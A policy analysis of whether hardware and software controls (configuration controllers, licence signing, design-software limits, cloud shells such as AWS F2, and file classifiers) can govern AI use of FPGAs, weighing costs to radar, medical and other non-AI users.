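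The cache controls do not carry over to a classic FPGA, where designers build their own buffers from small memory blocks. A limit on external memory carries over better, because text generation on an FPGA depends heavily on that memory. If AMD halved the Alveo V80's memory bandwidth, the card's top text generation speed for a single user would halve.

A buyer can design around some of these limits. Microsoft's Brainwave kept its weights in on-chip memory, which a cap on external bandwidth would not affect. On the VU13P, designers build the memory controller's logic in the fabric, so the chip has no complete fixed controller to slow down. They can also use a clock signal from outside the chip.

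Limits on transceivers would make it harder to join many chips into a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between AI chips could enforce a maximum cluster size. FPGA makers could restrict their transceivers in a similar way, but base stations and routers need as many fast links as an AI cluster does. The controller would have to distinguish the two uses to limit only clusters.

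### What the controller cannot determine

A configuration controller can check who signed a configuration file and whether anyone has altered it, but it cannot determine what the resulting circuit is for. A radar filter and a neural network both consist largely of multiplications and additions, and their configuration files may use the same DSP blocks in the same mode. The controller can refuse to start the chip or slow its fixed parts, but either measure affects a radar filter as much as a neural network.

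This problem is milder on GPUs, because every GPU program sends instructions through units that the maker designed. In 2021 Nvidia tried to recognise and slow cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie avoids distinguishing between workloads and expects this to make licensing simpler. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, though they are weak protection against a hostile owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging. FPGA fabric has no instructions to count unless the buyer's design includes a processor.

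The makers' control therefore depends on how much of a chip's arithmetic is in fixed circuits. On AMD's VC2802, the AI engines supply 89 per cent of the eight-bit performance that AMD claims for the chip. Limiting the engines would remove most of the chip's value for AI and leave the fabric free for other work. Future chips could also include security blocks that can each switch off the logic around them. Ansari describes a proposal for such blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. One block for each of the 144 engines in AMD's 2VE3858 would use fewer than 6 million of the chip's 36 billion transistors.

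A reconfigurable dataflow accelerator such as SambaNova's SN40L is even easier to govern than an FPGA because all its multipliers are fixed. Its maker could count their operations or switch them off, much as Nvidia could with its own chips.

On a classic FPGA, a maker could add similar blocks to the DSP circuits, but these would not cover multipliers built from lookup tables, which can supply more than half of the arithmetic on a device with a very large fabric. The maker could still stop the whole chip, so a classic FPGA can enforce a licence for running time as well as any other chip can, but not one that permits radar and forbids AI.

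### Offline devices and safety-critical equipment

Many FPGAs work in places without a network, such as aircraft, factory machines and clinics. Timed signals cannot verify the location of these chips, and a rule that treated no response as a failed check would wrongly fail all of them. Licensing can still work, because an owner can email in a list of chip identities and carry the licences to the machines by hand. That is tolerable for 50 cards in one secure facility, but a burden for a company with equipment in 10,000 clinics.

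The objection to shut-offs is more serious, because people may die if a ventilator or an air-traffic radar stops when its licence expires. A regulator could reduce the risk by issuing several licences in advance, as Petrie suggests, or by having the controller check only at power-on and never stop a working chip. Neither removes the risk entirely, since some equipment has to start in an emergency. Ma and Forzani prefer slowing a GPU to shutting it down, partly because a shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chip. But slowing a control circuit that must respond within a millisecond would also make it fail.

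False alarms would also hurt honest owners. To deter tampering, Petrie wants a chip to forfeit its remaining allowance if its usage meters disagree, but a faulty meter would trigger the same penalty.

The better reply is to keep shut-offs out of embedded equipment. The Chip Security Act's data-centre test would exempt most of it, and the June amendment does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches anywhere. A maker could also use a factory fuse to activate a mechanism in the data-centre version of a chip and leave it off in the embedded version. Inspectors would then have a physical difference between near-identical products such as the VC2802 and the VE2802. But smugglers would also know to buy the embedded version, so BIS would still have to watch for large orders of it.

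### Back doors

Foreign buyers may fear that a mechanism for checking licences could also be used to spy on them or disable their equipment. This fear is reasonable for any chip, and more so for an FPGA, whose controller handles the buyer's whole design in readable form. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends open designs and international reviews in which the designers justify each choice. If two blocs still distrust each other, each could supply a security processor, and the chip would lock unless the processors' outputs matched.

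AMD and Altera currently publish general descriptions of their security features but release the detailed manuals only under non-disclosure agreements. AMD's public loader code is an exception. AMD could keep this code open while stopping customers from replacing it, provided that customers could confirm that the signed version matches the published source. Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign each licence as protection against a stolen key. This would also make it harder for one government to issue or forge licences alone, but it would not stop a government from cutting off a foreign customer, because a government that refuses to sign may be able to block the licence. A location check without any shut-off function is easier to defend because the worst it can do is disclose where a chip is.

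### Chips already made

New fixed circuits cannot be added to chips that have already been made. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that AI accelerators with built-in governance hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a maker starts work on them. This estimate assumes that AI companies replace their chips every few years, but FPGAs stay on sale and in use for much longer.

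Firmware updates could add governance functions to some of these chips. Altera could put a new function into all future versions of its design software, but owners of existing Agilex chips would receive it only if they recompiled a design with a new version. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of easier export licensing for future purchases, which might persuade a cloud company but not someone who bought a few cards second-hand. For a Versal already in use, AMD would need the owner to voluntarily burn AMD's key into the fuses, and there may be no room for it if the owner has already filled the slots. AMD's older UltraScale+ FPGAs, including the VU13P, load their configuration through hard-wired logic and have no controller firmware to update.

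Petrie and Aarne also consider adding governance hardware to the board around an existing chip, for example by replacing the network interface or the management controller. On an FPGA server card, a new management controller could require a licence before switching on the power. A determined owner could evade this by moving the chip to another board, so the makers would also need a sealed enclosure. Retrofitting most FPGAs already in use this way would cost more than a regulator could justify, so inspections and sales records would remain the only practical checks.

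## Whether control over configuration files could govern what an FPGA computes

The configuration controller cannot distinguish a radar filter from a neural network, but someone who examines the configuration file, or the design behind it, has more information for doing so. A regulator could therefore try to govern the file instead of the chip. An authority could sign each permitted file, the chipmaker could set its design software to block certain files, or a cloud operator could build and check the files for its customers.

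### An authority that signs every permitted file

Controllers in recent AMD and Altera chips can already reject a file that lacks the right signature. Today the owner normally chooses the key. Under this scheme a government agency, or the chipmaker acting for it, would hold the key instead:

1. The designer sends the authority the source code, the finished configuration file and a statement of what the design is for.
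2. The authority compiles the source code itself and confirms that it gets the same file.
3. If it permits the design, it signs the file.
4. The controller checks the signature whenever the chip starts, and leaves the fabric blank if the check fails.

The authority has to compile the source code because a configuration file is hard to interpret on its own, and makers do not fully document the format. Chen and Liu (2020), in *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method*, located the bits for each column of logic blocks by repeatedly configuring the columns. Even with such a map, an unused component can look the same as one left at its default setting, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware reverse engineering. Source code is readable, but the authority needs the designer's software version and settings to reproduce the file exactly.

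One signature per product would not be enough, because many FPGAs can reload part of their fabric while the rest keeps running, and each partial configuration file would need its own approval. The FlexLLM design, for instance, alternates between one file for reading prompts and another for writing answers.

Engineers also have to load unapproved files while debugging. The authority could supply development chips that accept any file, but a buyer trying to evade the controls would then want only those chips. Rationing them would hold back a company that needs thousands of FPGAs for inference, but would do little to limit chip prototyping, which needs only a handful.

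Petrie and Aarne propose that different kinds of updates to governance rules on AI chips could require approval from different stakeholders. If the same approach were applied to FPGA configuration files, the chipmaker alone might approve a correction to an existing design, while a new AI processor would need signatures from several governments. Someone would still have to decide which revisions count as corrections.

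### Design software that refuses or records

Nearly all designs for large AMD and Altera FPGAs pass through the maker's software, AMD's Vivado or Altera's Quartus. This software processes the design before converting it into a configuration file, so it can count the DSP blocks, read the clock speeds and list the transceivers in use. After routing, it could compare those numbers with a limit and write the file only if the design doesn't exceed the limit. Alternatively, it could write the file and attach a record of the numbers for a regulator to inspect.

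Milder forms of such control already exist. When a design's signals cannot arrive within a clock cycle, Amazon Web Services' development kit still produces the output, but adds "VIOLATED" to its name and warns the customer. For years, the free edition of Xilinx's Vivado design software sent the company statistics on how much of a chip each design used.

The regulator could not trust a record signed with a key hidden in software on the buyer's own computer, because the key would not stay secret for long. The software would instead have to send the design, or a summary of it, to a server at AMD or Altera that holds the key. This server would be an automated form of the signing authority, and reaching it would require an internet connection, which defence companies often forbid on their design computers.

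Old copies of the software are also a problem because they keep working. Chen and Liu generated their files with five versions of Vivado released over about three years, and AWS's current kit supports four. A buyer could avoid a new restriction by using last year's version, unless the chip itself requires the signed record. The maker can add that requirement most easily when it launches a new family of chips, since old versions of the software cannot compile for it, but FPGAs already on sale would remain outside the scheme.

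### Amazon's cloud as a working example

A cloud operator owns the chips and can decide what they load. AWS rents out F2 instances, machines with up to eight AMD VU47P FPGAs, which are close relatives of the VU13P but have stacked memory in the package. Amazon reserves part of each chip for its own circuits, which it calls the shell. According to AWS, the current shell leaves 88 per cent of the chip's resources for customers' designs.

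The customer submits a design checkpoint, a complete description of the placed and routed circuit, rather than a configuration file. She produces it by compiling her design against the shell with Vivado, which takes 30 to 90 minutes for Amazon's own examples. She uploads it with a short manifest that includes the identification numbers the card will show to its host computer. Amazon then turns the checkpoint into a compiled, encrypted and signed image, which can take hours for a large design, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*. The customer receives an identifier, which she uses to load the image. On the older F1 instances, she could not see or handle the configuration file at all, according to a reply in *aws f1 instance generates afis*, a thread on Amazon's support forum.

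Amazon checks designs at several points. AWS's shell specification requires any design that uses the stacked memory to connect that memory to a monitor in the shell, and image creation fails without this connection. When the image loads, Amazon uses the identification numbers to validate its signature. Nassar, Krautter and colleagues report in *Meta-Scanner* that cloud providers also run design-rule checks, which catch some circuits whose output feeds straight back into their input. Thousands of these loops switching at once can draw enough power to crash an FPGA.

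The shell monitors the customer's design while it runs. If the customer's circuits do not respond to an ordinary request from the host within eight microseconds, the shell ends the request for them. If the shell detects an access to an undefined address in the memory controller, it resets that part of the memory and blocks it until the customer reloads the image.

Customers cannot alter the shell, and it limits what their designs can reach. The card has only two external interfaces, an eight-lane PCI Express 4.0 link to the host and one module of ordinary memory. Customers therefore have no direct high-speed link between FPGAs.

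All of these measures protect Amazon's hardware and its service. AWS's developer guides describe no check on what a design is for. But the arrangement already solves problems that a signing authority would face. Amazon produces the file from the checkpoint, so it does not have to verify that the two match. It can also keep a list of every image and who loaded it where, which would supply the reference values that a regulator lacks when a chip attests to an unfamiliar file. One image can run on many machines, according to AWS's *create-fpga-image*. A single review could therefore cover hundreds of FPGAs.

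Ansari rates an operator's billing and hardware records as a form of monitoring that governments could use now, and identity checks on customers as feasible soon. The weakness of identity checks is that a customer can divide the work among several providers.

### Recognising circuits from their configuration files

A reviewer with many files to check would want software that recognises what each one does. Researchers have built such classifiers, mostly to find known circuits or catch malicious ones.

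| Study | Data | What the classifier looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Liu | 18,286 files for 15 encryption applications | ten cryptographic functions | 98.1% mean average precision |
| Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* | 1,383 files from 23 benchmark designs | hidden malicious circuits | F1 score of 0.91 |
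| Nassar and colleagues | 475 designs, 38% of them malicious | risk of crashing a shared FPGA | 97.9% accuracy |

(Mean average precision and the F1 score both combine the share of targets that a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct.)

Chen and Liu turned each unencrypted configuration file into a black-and-white picture of the chip that shows which groups of lookup tables the design uses. They then trained a standard image-recognition network to draw a box around each cryptographic function and name it. The network also worked on two applications that were not in the training data, though these contained functions built the same way as those in training. Large functions were easy to find, but the score fell to 86 per cent for Serpent, a cipher that occupies little of the chip.

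For AI, the main drawback of this method is that it ignores the settings of the DSP blocks and memory blocks, which make up most of a neural-network accelerator. Chen and Liu discarded these settings because memory use varies with the size of the data and might confuse the classifier.

Stahle-Smith and colleagues fed a neural network a sample of 4,096 bytes from each file, together with 278 statistics such as how often each byte value occurs, without trying to map the file. A second classifier sorted the designs into seven families, including cryptography, communications and processors, with almost no errors. However, the team produced the 1,383 files from only 23 designs by changing the placement and routing settings. The paper does not describe keeping all variants of a design together when splitting the files into training and test data, so the classifier may partly have recognised designs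 from its training data. Screening took 16.4 seconds per file on a small board, and the team projects that a dedicated circuit could cut the slowest step from 15 seconds to about 46 milliseconds.

The tool built by Nassar and colleagues comes closest to what a cloud operator could do. It runs after the operator has compiled the customer's design, and uses five features, including how much of the chip the design fills and how often identical pieces of configuration recur. It sorts designs by the risk they pose to the hardware. The operator refuses the most dangerous designs, places the safe ones freely, and never puts two doubtful ones on the same FPGA. The labels don't indicate a design's function.

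None of these studies tried to recognise neural-network accelerators. Gohringer, Hübner and colleagues (2019), in *IP Core Identification in FPGA Configuration Files using Machine Learning Techniques*, also looked for a known module. There appears to be no published test of whether AI accelerators can be recognised in configuration files, although nothing suggests that one would be especially hard to run. The closest study, *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (2023), distinguished eight accelerators, including neural-network circuits, by measuring their data traffic as they ran. An operator that controls the shell could measure that traffic directly. In conventional data centres, Ansari reports, classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise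 their work.

Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms if AI designs are rare. Suppose one in every hundred files contains an AI accelerator and the classifier is right 98 per cent of the time for files with and without one. Out of 10,000 files, it would correctly flag 98 of the 100 that contain an accelerator and wrongly flag 198 of the other 9,900. About two-thirds of the files it sent for review would contain no AI accelerator.

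### Radar and neural networks use the same arithmetic

A more accurate classifier would still have to distinguish designs that are nearly identical in structure. For example, a radar with 64 antennas that receives from 16 directions at once multiplies every antenna's signal by a weight for each direction and adds the results, as a neural network layer does with its inputs. Each signal and each weight is a pair of numbers, so multiplying them takes four ordinary multiplications, and the whole calculation takes 64 × 16 × 4 = 4,096 per sample. At 100 million samples per second with 16-bit numbers, the radar needs a TPP of 13, about the same as an eight-billion-weight language model generating 100 tokens per second for one user.

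Base stations combine antenna signals using weighted sums, and video equipment applies grids of weights to neighbouring pixels, much as image-recognition networks do. A reviewer would have to look at the circuitry around the multipliers to tell such designs from AI accelerators. A radar takes in a steady stream of data from its antennas and needs few stored weights, whereas a language model rereads gigabytes of weights from memory for every token. These differences would identify many ordinary designs, but they would not help with a radar that uses a neural network to identify its targets, and more equipment now combines signal processing with neural networks.

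### A processor that can run any model

Approving a configuration file determines what an FPGA is used for only if the file contains the model. In a custom pipeline, the designer can store the weights in the chip's memory blocks, whose starting contents come from the configuration file. An authority could then approve one particular network, such as one that detects cracks in pipes. It would have to approve a new file each time the owner retrained the network.

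A general processor built in the fabric takes the model as data. AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit, an example in *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025), works this way. So does a tool from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, in which the user separately chooses a trained network and a ready-made configuration file for the board. In one example, the network recognizes handwritten digits. The configuration file contains nothing about that task, and the user can pair it with another network that the processor supports.

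An authority could approve only processors that lack some operation that language models need. That might work for a fixed task such as image recognition, but developers can often build a missing operation from simpler ones, with some loss of speed. The authority could also require the processor to accept only signed models. It would then be reviewing the models themselves, and an owner with a signed processor that omitted the check could still run unsigned models.

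### Pay-per-use schemes as a precedent for metering

An authority that cannot control which model a processor runs might still measure how much the processor is used. Sellers of ready-made FPGA circuits have faced a similar problem, because a customer who pays once can load the circuit into any number of chips. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) cites four academic schemes that would charge by use or by device. One ties the licence to a physically unclonable function, the circuit that gives each chip its own value.

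In principle, a scheme that charges by use can meter that use with a licence server, which counts each release of a circuit's key, or with a counter inside the circuit, which stops the work when the paid allowance runs out. A counter inside the circuit is attractive for governance because the designer knows which signal marks a completed multiplication or a finished token, whereas the configuration controller can only measure time. A 64-bit counter needs about 64 lookup tables, a negligible part of a chip with 1.7 million.

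Signing would make such a counter enforceable. The authority could sign only AI processor designs that include the counter, and the chip would not load a version with it removed. The count would have to be stored in secure memory to survive a loss of power, and this storage is limited by the same shortage of fuses that limits offline licensing.

But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because a regulator needs a meter in every design that could run AI, including designs that their makers call signal processors. A seller needs to meter only its own circuit, since a customer who builds a different one owes it nothing.

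### Limits that ignore the purpose of a design

If limits applied to quantities that a reviewer can count, the reviewer would not have to judge what a design is for. The design software or a cloud operator could add up the DSP blocks in a design, multiply by their clock speed and bit length, and reject anything above a set TPP. Either could also limit how many AI engines a file switches on in an adaptive SoC. Multipliers built from lookup tables are harder to count, because the same tables might be used for other logic.

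A limit on arithmetic speed would slow some AI uses far more than others. With a cap of 50 TPP at eight bits, an FPGA could perform about 3.1 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Processing a 2,000-token prompt with a model of eight billion weights would then take at least five seconds, compared with less than one second at the VU13P's advertised peak. Generating the answer for one user would be no slower, because memory bandwidth limits that step.

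Limiting memory bandwidth would slow the writing. An F2 FPGA reads its stacked memory at up to 460 gibibytes (about 494 gigabytes) per second, enough for roughly 60 tokens per second with the same model. A cap of 80 gigabytes per second would reduce that to ten. Amazon could not impose such a cap with its present shell, which monitors the stacked memory's controller but leaves that controller in the customer's portion of the chip. Amazon would have to move the controller into the shell or insert its own circuit between the controller and the customer's design.

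Limits on links between chips look the most practical, because Amazon's shell already restricts them. But they would have to be very strict to prevent inference. If eight F2 FPGAs shared the eight-billion-weight model, they could read all of its weights in about two milliseconds. In that time each would have to send roughly half a megabyte to the others, or 250 megabytes per second, which is about a sixtieth of what the PCI Express link can carry. Link limits are more useful against training, where chips exchange far more data, and against large prototypes, whose speed depends on how many signals can cross between FPGAs.

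All of these caps also affect radar and video designs. A regulator would have to set them high enough for ordinary customers or grant exceptions, and for each exception request it would again have to determine what the design is for.

### Secrecy, delay and the number of designs

Many companies would object most strongly to showing anyone their designs. A configuration file may contain years of work on a radar or a trading system, and it often contains other companies' work too. *AgEncID* (2023) describes a cloud operator that obtains circuits from several outside suppliers, some as source code and others as finished configuration files. The company that assembles a product may have no right to give its suppliers' source code to a government. Amazon's kit encrypts designs by default before customers upload them, though Amazon's tools must read a design checkpoint to build an image from it.

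A regulator could reduce this burden by asking only for totals, such as the number of DSP blocks and the memory bandwidth. Totals are enough to enforce a cap, but not to determine whether a design is an AI accelerator.

Approval delays would matter because FPGA designs change often. A team that loads one new file every working day would need about 250 approvals a year for a single product. Even a one-day review would double the time between finding an error and testing the correction, which could be dangerous when the error is in a medical scanner or an aircraft.

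The number of files would overwhelm human reviewers. If 10,000 FPGA users each submitted 20 files a year, and a reviewer could check one file per working day, the authority would need about 900 reviewers. Screening the files first with the 98 per cent classifier from the earlier example would leave about 5,900 for closer review, which is enough work for 27 people. But the classifier would miss 40 AI designs each year, and a company whose file was rejected could recompile a slightly different version and try again.

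### Confining review to large devices or cloud operators

Device size is a poor criterion for deciding which FPGAs' files to review. A rule that covered only the largest devices would exempt most medical and industrial products, but it would fall mainly on companies that prototype chips. Unless review were confined to totals, it would delay these companies the most, because they load a new file after every correction. It would also require the most disclosure from them, because their files contain the design of an unreleased chip, which is probably the company's most valuable secret.

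Adaptive SoCs with many AI engines would be a better target. There are few such models, and a rule could require approval only for configuration files that switch on more than a certain number of engines. Radar and wireless companies also use the engines, so the authority would still receive designs unrelated to AI, but far fewer.

Confining review to cloud operators would be the least disruptive option. Amazon already compiles each customer's design into an image and makes customers wait for it, so an automatic count of multipliers would add little delay and would not reveal the design to anyone new. An operator could also combine the count with the customer's identity and the number of FPGAs rented, which together may be better evidence of the purpose than the circuit is. The operator should question any customer who rents hundreds of FPGAs, loads the same multiplier-heavy image on all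 of them and runs them day and night, regardless of the classifier's result.

This would not cover anyone who buys FPGA cards and installs them in a private server room, as a buyer trying to avoid GPU controls would probably do. It also depends on trust in the operator. Petrie and Aarne consider cloud providers plausible intermediaries for domestic regulation, but doubt that rival countries would agree on a company to inspect their AI work. A Chinese customer who did not want Amazon to count its multipliers could rent from a Chinese cloud company, which would have no duty to report to BIS.
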